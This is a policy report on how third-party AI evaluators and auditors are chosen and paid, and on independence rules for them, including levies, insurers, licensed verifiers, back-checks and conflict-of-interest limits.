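The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, give it a narrow assignment and receive a favourable report. That firm would be judging its own work, as Andersen did when it audited Enron, but the accord has no definition of an assessor that would exclude it.

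Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. She could still be right about the missing definition, but her interest is a reason for more caution about her suggestion that accreditation could help fill the gap, since an accredited firm may know a lot about controls and little about how to test a model. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

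The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published a day before the accord, argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators they choose. That is overstated, because government institutes also test some models. But the accord lets developers choose their assessors, so it does little to change this reliance.

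### California and Congress

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to hire an outside auditor every year. State regulators would have written binding rules to protect the auditors' independence.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. The final law doesn't require developers to hire evaluators, or that any they do hire be independent. Developers can face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their duties, but a developer could comply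 by stating truthfully that no outsider took part.

The idea of compulsory audits has survived. In October, News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries wanted them, while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An evaluator's verdict could then delay a launch, so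 developers would have a much stronger reason to want a favourable verdict.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change who evaluates AI systems, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer for a fee or an invitation. They might still hope for a better-paid job at the company, so the government would need rules on job negotiations and cooling-off periods for its own staff as well.

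### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the White House accord and the American bills, because the accord doesn't define independence and the bills aren't law. "General rule only" means a broad ban on conflicts of interest or dependence may apply, but the text has no specific limit. The penalties apply mainly to the company under review, and none of these texts sets a fine for an evaluator who writes a lenient report.

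| | AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | AEF-1: disclose; letter: no ownership of evaluators by AI companies | General rule only | General rule only | No direct or material indirect interest during the audit |
| Contingent fees | Barred by the letter | Barred | General rule only | General rule only |
| Other services | Letter: no other significant business | None related to the audit for 12 months before and after | General rule only | No involvement with the software |
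| Look-back period | None for past jobs | 12 months for related services | None | None for jobs or shares; unlimited for work on the software |
| Rotation | None | After 10 consecutive years | None | None |
| Publication | Letter: findings and evidence, with limited redactions | Within three months, with confidential details removed | Reports go to the AI Office; evaluators control publication | Employer publishes a summary |
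| Maximum penalty | None | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones |

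## Who else could choose and pay AI evaluators?

The best alternative to letting developers hire their own evaluators is probably a compulsory levy on developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators. Developers could then no longer pick lenient evaluators. The leading developers could easily afford the levy, but finding enough qualified evaluators would be much harder. Developers could also pool their money voluntarily, or governments, licensed private firms or insurers could take over choosing and paying evaluators, but each of these arrangements introduces another interest that could bias the evaluations.

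In an appendix on alternatives to payment by the audited company, Brundage and colleagues list several of these options, along with payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any of the alternatives yet because there is little evidence on how well these work. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few direct tests.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the results? | Whose interest could bend the judgement? |
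|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pooled by developers | The fund's managers | Developers, voluntarily | Depends on the fund's terms | Developers as a group |
| Levy with assignment | A regulator or separate administrator | Developers, by law | Developer and regulator in full, public in summary | The regulator |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | The government, then whoever it tells | A government that wants its AI industry to succeed |
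| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Developer, verifier and licensing body | A verifier that wants to keep its client |
| Insurers | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through premiums | Mainly insurer and developer | An insurer that wants to limit claims |

### A fund pooled by developers

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators. They cite the history of the safety inspection organisation TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into TÜV.

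Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Evaluators would have to stop evaluating a given developer after a set period.

The fund wouldn't need a new law, and an evaluator that annoyed one developer could still get work. But the fund would depend on developers as a group. If its evaluators adopted a test that every leading model failed, all the contributors would have a reason to pay less or press for different managers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and can't take it back, but the board still relies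 on Meta for further payments, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues.

Developers can also refuse to join a voluntary fund, and the least careful ones have the most reason to refuse. Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would see the evaluators' reports, so developers might still be able to keep bad results private.

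A proposal in Lawfare would give an industry body legal authority. Its model is FINRA, through which American brokers govern themselves under binding rules that the government can change. The Frontier Model Forum already includes every major developer except xAI, but it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Even if it gained all three, developers would still have a large say in the rules for their own evaluators.

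### A levy, with a regulator assigning evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues offer the fullest proposal for a levy. Developers would be legally required to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

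The administrator would pay evaluators as they finished agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator wouldn't see the findings. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

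US drug regulation has worked in a similar way since 1992. Companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

Under a levy, evaluators would want to please whoever assigns the work. If the industry captured the administrator, lenient evaluators might keep getting the best assignments. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would prevent this but ignore differences in skill. An administrator free to choose the most skilled evaluator for each job could also use that freedom to favor lenient ones.

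Late payment is another danger. A large accounting firm can wait six months for a public body to pay, but an evaluator with 20 staff may go out of business in that time. Kalkar and colleagues propose collecting the money in advance and keeping a reserve, which would reduce this risk.

Developers also have a fair objection about security, because every new team of evaluators adds people who could leak a model's weights or a dangerous finding. The Frontier Model Forum warns that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Kalkar and colleagues suggest background and security checks, controlled computer environments and the loss of official status for evaluators who mishandle secrets. Keeping the same evaluator for about two years would also limit the number of people with access, but it would let the evaluator grow closer to the developer.

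### What a levy might cost

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers, or about six releases a year for each. If the levy covers five developers and every release counts as major, that makes about 30 major releases a year.

Suppose also that each evaluation takes 15 people two months, and that each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads. The staff then cost $1 million per evaluation. Allow another $1 million for computing, secure facilities and specialist advice. If a second team repeats 20% of the evaluations in full, as a back-check, the yearly cost is:

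- first evaluations: 30 × $2 million = $60 million
- back-checks: 6 × $2 million = $12 million
- total: $72 million

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion in revenue, according to PolicyRisk. If all five developers earned that much, the levy would take 0.29% of their combined $25 billion, and a smaller share if they earned more. Adding 25% for administration would raise the 0.29% to 0.36%. If each evaluation cost $10 million instead of $2 million, the total before administration would be $360 million, or 1.4% of the $25 billion.

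The back-checks could substantially change evaluators' incentives. In the earlier shading example, an honest bad report cost the evaluator an expected $600,000 in lost business, and exposure of a false pass cost it $5 million. If back-checks cover 20% of evaluations and catch a false pass 60% of the time, the chance of exposure is 12% and the expected penalty is also $600,000. Assignment would then make honesty the less expensive choice. If a bad report lowered the chance of future work by 5 percentage points instead of 30, the expected cost of honesty would fall to $100,000.

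Staffing is a bigger constraint than money. The 36 evaluations would keep 90 people busy all year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, with perhaps a few hundred people in the whole field, including government institutes. A levy could pay to train more people, but probably not in its first year, so the regulator might have to start with only the most capable new models.

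If developers paid for each evaluation, they would have a reason to describe a major new model as a minor update. Charging them a fixed share of revenue instead would avoid this.

### Government evaluators

A government could also evaluate AI systems itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. Government evaluators can get security clearance, which helps with questions such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the knowledge needed to answer them may be secret even from the developer.

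Hiring is harder. Public salaries rise slowly and often have legal caps, which strengthens the pull of a better-paid job at a developer.

The government may also have its own reasons to want a favourable result. It may see the country's AI companies as a source of growth, tax revenue or military strength, and be reluctant to announce that the leading one has built something dangerous. An official evaluator could face pressure from a minister even if no developer had any power over it. Governments also seldom publish much about their tests, though the UK institute publishes more than most.

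A government may test for the wrong things. China requires generative AI to uphold the state's political values as well as avoid discrimination and violence. Under its technical standard, models must refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. These targets are measurable, but the state and the public may disagree widely about which questions a model should refuse.

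Governments needn't develop every evaluation themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also considers having them work with contractors or give grants to outside organisations. A government could keep the tests that need secret knowledge and fund outsiders to develop the rest. The outsiders would want their grants renewed, but they would be freer than officials to publish an awkward result.

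### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which one and switch later. Hadfield and Clark hope that the profits would attract investment in better ways to test and control AI, which they think governments are badly placed to invent.

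The firms would compete on cost and efficiency. They shouldn't be able to compete on leniency, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any firm that didn't achieve the required outcomes. For example, a firm could lose its licence if the cars it supervised crashed too often.

This works less well for rare disasters. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is testing whether a model would help terrorists make biological weapons. If no attack happens for ten years, a careful verifier and a careless one will have the same record. The government would then have to judge their methods or test the models again, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

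Hadfield and Clark admit that their system would fail if governments didn't pay for strong oversight. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded American supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also argue that governments can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. That may be true for AI in banking or cars, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so there might be as many verifiers as developers. If one verifier served half the market, the government would hesitate to close it. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that AI companies might buy up the new verifiers.

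American lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, the Commerce Department would license and oversee the verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, while a separate auditor would check whether the developer followed it. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval can help a company in court. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. That phrase will be hard to apply if the developer pays the auditor.

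The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under licensing schemes. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Even Fathom, the main group promoting licensed verifiers, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than the compulsory checks it wants for catastrophic risks.

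### Insurers that inspect what they cover

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the resulting accidents. This gives insurers a better incentive than verifiers, which collect their fees either way and may never suffer for a mistake.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how insurers could require developers to meet safety standards before offering cover, inspect them, charge riskier ones more and refuse claims after gross negligence. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance services, though he finished the research before joining. He was responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer.

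One reason to doubt insurers is that they want to reduce claims, which isn't the same as reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might likewise prefer that nobody write down a model's faults. Trout thinks the remedy is to require more disclosure and make it clearer who is liable.

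Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer's insurance pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the expected claim is only $1 million. An inspection that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected damage but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that on it.

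Trout replies that insurers can price rare disasters well when they cover them knowingly. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated it at one in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate such risks with little data, but they must also be willing to cover them. Trout himself notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they already face.

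Several proposals try to get round this limit:

- **A mutual.** Trout suggests that developers form a nonprofit insurer that they own together. Each would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to watch them, but the developers would again control the body that judges them.
- **A government backstop.** CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't. This would protect victims, but insurers would have no money at stake beyond their own share.
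- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer unless a defined disaster occurs. They would want honest evaluations before they invested, though someone would still have to decide whether AI had caused the disaster.

Without such a scheme, the richest developers might insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and then no outsider would have a reason to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. For instance, an insurer could do a lot to reduce faulty medical advice, but it would be a weak check on a model that might escape its developer's control.

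### Who would check the evaluators?

Whoever hires the evaluators, someone should also check their work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. There is better evidence for PCAOB inspections than for most other measures meant to keep financial auditors independent. The nonprofit would set standards, accredit AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or remove their accreditation for serious failures. A government would approve the standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than government salaries to attract skilled staff.

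Such a body could be captured too. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it several sources of money, letting more than one government appoint and remove its board members, and filling a significant part of the board with people from outside AI and auditing. Shared control would make it harder for one government to protect its own companies, but governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on a standard.

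Kalkar and colleagues would bar the overseer from doing evaluations, so that it never judged its own work. It would review a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the overseer reconsidered its licence.

The overseer would need to hire from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators, and at first many of its inspectors would probably be reviewing former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which would bring in people with fewer ties to developers. Until a law creates the overseer, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of auditors' work. A useful test would be to give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This would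 not require a new law, but the reviewers would need some of their funding to come from outside the companies whose auditors they were testing.

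## What independence standard would suit AI oversight?

An independence standard for AI oversight should be stricter for evaluators whose judgement has greater consequences. One careless rater barely changes a model, but an auditor who wrongly approves a model may mislead regulators, insurers and customers. This report proposes a standard with four tiers: raters; red-teamers and subject experts; third-party evaluators whose findings a developer cites in a release decision; and auditors who give a formal opinion.

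The last column of the table gives the best support for each rule. "Experiment" means researchers randomly assigned people or firms to different conditions. "Field data" means they studied real firms or publications without random assignment, and "analogy" means the rule mainly follows practice in other fields. None of the experiments involved AI evaluators, so applying even the best-supported rules to AI requires some analogy.

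A "lead" is anyone who directs the work or signs the report, and a "rival" is any other company that builds leading models. A dash means there is no rule.

| Rule | Raters | Red-teamers and subject experts | Third-party evaluators | Auditors | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer or a rival | – | Disclose above $10,000 | Leads: none; others: disclose above $10,000, only advise above $1 million | None, except for advisers who disclose | Field data |
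| Donors with a large stake | – | – | 25% of income from any one, unless already committed | 15% of income from any one | Analogy |
| Contingent fees | Only for questions with a certain answer | Only for faults that others can reproduce | Barred | Barred | Experiment |
| Income from one developer | – | – | 25% | 15% | Analogy |
| Other services | – | Disclose | None on the same subject for 12 months before and after | None of any kind for 12 months before and after | Analogy |
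| Free credits | – | Disclose | Count as income unless used to test the giver's models | Same | Analogy |
| Look-back period | – | Disclose 4 years | Disclose 4 years; leads wait 1 year | Disclose 4 years; leads wait 2 years | Analogy |
| Cooling-off period | – | – | Leads: 6 months | Leads: 12 months | Field data |
| Job talks | – | Disclose | Stop work at once | Stop work at once | Field data |
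| Blind rating | All comparisons of rivals | – | 10% of subjective scores | 10% of subjective scores | Experiment |
| Publication | Developer publishes its instructions | Own findings after 90 days | No veto; 30 days to request redactions | Same, with the full text to a regulator | Field data |
| Public register | Comparisons meant for publication | Each project | Each evaluation | Each audit | Field data |
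| Back-checks | 5% of ratings | Every reported fault and 10% of failed searches | 20% of evaluations | 20% of audits | Experiment |
| Penalties | No pay for invented ratings | Removal from the project | Up to 1 year's suspension, and a fine | Up to 3 years' suspension, and a fine | Field data |

Most of the numbers are judgement calls, and a regulator should change any that prove too strict or too loose.

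### Shares and donors

> Leads and their spouses, partners and dependants may not directly own shares or options in the developer or a rival. Other team members must disclose such holdings above $10,000, and anyone whose holdings exceed $1 million may only advise.

The best evidence for this rule comes from credit ratings, where Moody's was more generous to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested. Owning shares in a developer's rival could instead make an evaluator too harsh. Diversified funds don't count as direct holdings because one evaluation would barely change a fund's value. Transluce already makes this distinction.

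Parents, siblings and adult children need a separate limit. US auditors' close relatives may own up to 5% of a client, but 5% of a developer worth $500 billion would be $25 billion. Leads should instead disclose any holding above $100,000 that they know one of these relatives has. A lead auditor with such a holding to disclose should also step aside.

The rule is hardest on former employees of private developers because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. A developer that wants one of them to lead an evaluation could let them sell at its latest valuation. They would give up any later rise in the price, which could be worth millions, so some well-qualified people would probably keep their shares and advise on evaluations instead of leading them.

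> A third-party evaluator may get no more than 25% of its income from any one donor who owns over $1 million of the developer's shares, unless the donor has already committed the money for at least two years after the report.

The limit applies to each donor separately because a single large donor can punish an evaluator by withdrawing support, while 50 small donors would have to act together. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, and it could still comply if no one person gave too much. Its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave. Someone who left a developer a week before donating and still held $20 million of its shares wouldn't be included in those percentages, but the limit would apply to them.

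Nobody has shown that a donor's shares changed an AI evaluation, so the rule rests on an analogy with fees. Evaluators would have to ask donors about their investments, and some donors would refuse and give elsewhere. Because the field has few donors and losing them would hurt it, the rule lets evaluators keep money that the donor can no longer withdraw. This exception doesn't apply to auditors, because a donor who can't withdraw a gift can still decline to renew it.

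### Fees, credits and other business

> No third-party evaluator or auditor may accept payment that depends on its findings.

The coin-jar experiment showed how far such payment can distort advice. The ban would cause little disruption, since Apollo Research and SecureBio, an evaluator that tests biological risks, already refuse contingent fees. Bounties remain useful for faults that someone else can reproduce. A public body doesn't gain from a particular verdict, so it could also pay evaluators a bonus for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

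Even a flat fee gives an evaluator a reason to want the next contract, so a further rule limits how much the evaluator can depend on that contract.

A third-party evaluator may get no more than 25% of its income from one developer, and an auditor no more than 15%, averaged over two years.

The 25% limit comes from the earlier shading example. As under the levy, back-checks on 20% of evaluations give a false pass a 12% chance of discovery. Discovery brings a one-year suspension, which costs the evaluator a full year's income. An honest bad report raises the chance of losing the developer's next yearly fee by 30 percentage points. If that fee is a share s of the evaluator's income, honesty costs less than a false pass when

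0.30 × s < 0.12

so s must be below 40%. A cap of 25% leaves some margin in case the back-checks work less well than expected. A formal opinion covers more judgements that nobody can easily repeat, so auditors need a lower cap. At 15%, honesty is still cheaper if back-checks catch only 23% of the false passes they examine.

Accountants use similar limits, though there is little direct evidence that they work. Brundage and colleagues note that limits of 10% or 15% may be too low for AI because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator with four clients that pay equal amounts could just meet the 25% limit. A new evaluator couldn't, because its first client supplies all its income. Any evaluator over the limit should therefore have two years to meet it. Until then, another evaluator should review its reports on any developer that supplies more than 25% of its income before they are published.

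Money from a pooled fund or levy wouldn't count towards the cap if the developer couldn't withhold it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to pay it directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better but didn't yet exist.

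> A third-party evaluator may not sell the developer other services on the same subject for 12 months before and after its work, and an auditor may not sell the developer any other services in that period. Both must disclose what they buy from the developer.

Accenture shows why the rule should mention purchases. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even $200 million a year would be a tiny part of Accenture's income, so the 25% cap wouldn't restrict the firm. A firm that has built its work around a developer's product may not want to announce that the product is dangerous. But it also has good reason to find faults that could hurt its own business, so requiring evaluators to disclose their purchases seems better than barring a developer's customers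 from evaluating its products.

The evidence that consulting weakens financial audits is mixed, and an AI firm that helped build a developer's safeguards might understand them unusually well. But it would also be judging its own work, and the developer can ask it to share what it knows with another evaluator. Banning firms from advising and evaluating the same developer would mainly cost those firms business.

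> Free computing credits count as income from the developer, at list price, unless the evaluator uses them only to test that developer's models.

Under this rule, METR would have to put a value on the tokens it uses for its own research. If an evaluator with $9 million in other income received $1 million of credits for general use, the credits would make up 10% of its total income. List prices overstate what the credits cost the developer, and an evaluator might not have bought so many. But list prices are public, and evaluators would have an incentive to estimate low if they set the value themselves.

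### Jobs before and after an evaluation

> Everyone on the team must disclose any work for the developer or a rival in the past four years. Nobody may lead a third-party evaluation within one year of leaving the developer, or an audit within two years.

The four-year figure comes from the scientific journal PNAS. The disclosure half of the rule takes almost no effort, and Bak-Coleman notes that the conflict-of-interest policy of an international committee of medical journal editors is only about a page long. The waiting period has a bigger drawback, because it excludes people who have just left a developer, and they know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest employing such people as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, which could work here too. For example, a recent employee could explain how the developer logs its models' actions, while someone else judged whether the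 logs were good enough.

> A lead may not work for the developer for six months after a third-party evaluation, or 12 months after an audit.

Credit analysts who later joined companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before leaving. A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they've judged makes such favours less valuable. If a lead evaluator would earn $500,000 more a year at the developer, waiting six months costs them $250,000. This could put talented people off evaluation work, so the waiting period doesn't apply to junior staff or specialists who advise. It also won't stop someone who is willing to wait from favouring a future employer.

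> Anyone who applies for a job with the developer, discusses one or receives an offer must report it within two working days and stop work on the evaluation at once. Someone else must then review the work that person did after the talks began.

The largest US audit firms already need a policy much like this. An AI developer could abuse the rule, though, by offering a job to its toughest critic on the team. The standard should therefore bar developers from approaching evaluators about jobs during their work, and evaluators who refuse and report such an approach should be allowed to stay on. An evaluator in job talks with a rival developer should only have to disclose them, unless the evaluation compares the two companies' models.

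### Blind rating and publication

> Raters who compare rival developers' models may not see which developer made each answer or which one is paying.

Hiding who is paying should reduce the kind of bias the forensic experts showed. For third-party evaluations and audits, someone who doesn't know the developer's name should rescore 10% of the subjective judgements, such as how deceptive an answer is.

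Hiding the developers' names is easy but may fail, because raters can recognise a model's style. The organisers could ask raters afterwards to guess the developer behind each answer. If raters choosing between two developers guess correctly 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, the organisers should report this with the results.

> The evaluator decides what to publish. The developer has 30 days to request redactions, and only to protect security, privacy or intellectual property. The evaluator must state whether any redaction affected its conclusions.

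The antidepressant trials show how much control over publication can matter. Some AI developers have kept similar control. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Others have accepted SecureBio's terms, which give them no authority to redact unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody can take its findings out of context.

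When developers and evaluators disagree about which redactions are justified, an outside referee with access to the full text should settle the dispute, and neither side should choose the referee on its own. METR reported that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so a referee might not satisfy every reader. For formal audits, a regulator should also receive the unredacted report.

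Raters see too little to publish their own evaluations, so the developer should publish the instructions it gave them. Red-teamers could publish a fault 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if the developer fixes it. The referee could extend the wait for a fault that would help someone make a weapon.

### The public register

> Before testing begins, the evaluator must register the model, the questions, the method and who is paying. Within 60 days of the planned end date, it must record whether it finished the testing and where the results are.

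The register would expose evaluator shopping. In the earlier example, a reader who saw one favourable report was about 73% confident that the model was safe. If the register showed that four other evaluators had independently failed the same model, that confidence should fall below 2%.

As with medical trials, a register works only if someone compares the entries with the published reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to handle evaluators' accreditation, funding and independence, and it could also make these comparisons.

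Registration requires little more than filling in a form. Developers may reasonably object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model to competitors. Such entries could stay sealed until the release or for six months, whichever is shorter. The six-month limit should apply even if the developer cancels the release, because the company may still be using the model internally.

Evaluators who register a plan should still be free to follow up surprises. If they find an unexpected danger, they should investigate it and label that part of the report as unplanned.

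### Back-checks and penalties

> A second team, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, must repeat 20% of third-party evaluations and audits.

This rule has the strongest experimental support, although the Gujarat experiment tested back-checks only in combination with other changes. Under the cost assumptions used for the levy, the repeats would cost $12 million a year. The second team should rerun the measurements on the same version of the model. For broader judgements, it should read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's.

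A single disagreement between the teams would prove little, but if an evaluator's verdicts were more favourable than the second team's in nine cases out of ten, chance would be unlikely to explain it.

Evaluators can also run some checks themselves. SecureBio keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with nobody, and looks for models that do noticeably worse on those than on its other tasks. This could reveal that a developer had trained on the test, but it wouldn't reveal bias in the evaluator.

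> An evaluator that hides a conflict of interest, invents results or ignores clear evidence must correct its report publicly and may face a fine and suspension. A developer that hides a registered evaluation must not cite any other evaluation of that model.

Field data on financial auditors suggest that outside inspection makes them more willing to report problems. Suspension is a strong threat to a specialist but a weak one to a large consulting firm with other income, so the firm's fine should depend on the fees at stake. If a hidden problem has a 12% chance of being discovered, and reporting it would raise the risk of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the total penalty must exceed 2.5 times the value of that client's future work to make hiding the problem the worse financial choice.

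Heavy penalties for missed dangers could lead evaluators to fail models that are safe, in order to protect themselves. The penalties should therefore apply equally to reckless alarms, and never to honest mistakes made with sound methods. A regulator would need legal powers to impose fines. Until it has them, evaluators could agree by contract that they can be suspended, as a condition of joining the register.

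### What if few experts are free of ties?

The hardest objection to answer is that a strict standard would exclude many of the people who understand AI best, because they own shares in a developer, used to work for one or live with someone who works for one. Gyges thinks accountants' rules would probably make METR recuse itself from judging Anthropic, and few organisations could replace it.

A standard could bar people with stakes, recuse them from particular evaluations, or let them take part if they disclose their stakes. Brundage and colleagues combine these options by recommending that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. This leaves more experts eligible than barring everyone with a stake. Suppose only 20 people can judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, 12 of them own shares in a developer,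 and five developers each need a team of two. Barring all 12 would leave eight people for ten places. If only the leads must own no shares, five of the eight can lead and any of the other 15 people can fill the remaining five places.

Barring a specialist can also make an evaluation less accurate. Suppose a specialist notices a dangerous fault 80% of the time and a generalist only 50%. If the specialist's shares led them to dismiss one in five of the faults they noticed, they would still report the danger 64% of the time. The generalist would be the better choice only if the specialist dismissed more than 37.5% of those faults. Nobody knows the true figure for AI evaluators, but only a very strong bias would justify replacing an expert with someone who doesn't understand the subject. If a second expert who holds no shares is available, this calculation is no reason to keep the first.

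Recusing an evaluator protects the verdict from bias, but the evaluation loses that person's knowledge. Partial recusal, like the rule for American heart guidelines, would let specialists with a conflict of interest discuss the evidence but not vote on the conclusion. An expert with shares in the developer could run the biology tests and describe the results, and a lead without shares would decide what the results meant for the release.

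Under this arrangement, a lead who doesn't understand the biology may approve whatever the specialist suggests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest making leads sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. If back-checks always covered conclusions that depend on one conflicted specialist, a second specialist would see the same evidence, and I wouldn't add to the lead's duties.

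Requiring evaluators to disclose their financial stakes excludes no experts, but the experiments on advice suggest that disclosure doesn't reliably remove bias. It therefore works best as a minimum requirement for all evaluators, and is poor protection on its own when one person's verdict decides whether a system is released.

Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who recommend the funder's grants disclose their relevant investments, family, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team considers how serious a conflict is and whether anyone else could do the work, then decides whether to tell the other approvers, add an independent reviewer or recuse the person. AI evaluators could disclose the same kinds of interests and relationships, which would cover friendships that a rule about shares misses.

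For formal audits, an outside overseer should make the final decision about conflicts of interest, because an evaluator short of staff has a reason to call every conflict manageable. Any exemption should be published with an explanation of who else the evaluator tried to recruit, and it should expire after a year so that the shortage of experts doesn't become a permanent excuse. The shortage will also shrink once people know the rules, since a researcher who wants to lead evaluations can sell publicly traded shares in a day and plan a career around a one-year wait.

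### Three invented evaluators

A firm earns $10 million a year, 40% of it from one developer. That includes $3 million for testing the developer's models and $1 million for helping to design their safeguards. The firm wants the developer to cite the firm's safety tests in release decisions.

The firm must stop the design work, and another evaluator must test those safeguards for the next 12 months. The firm will then earn $3 million of its $9 million in revenue from the developer, or 33%. To lower that share to 25%, it needs another $3 million from other clients within two years, and until then another evaluator must review its reports on this developer. If it can't find the clients, it could cut its fees from the developer to $2 million, though it would have to do less testing.

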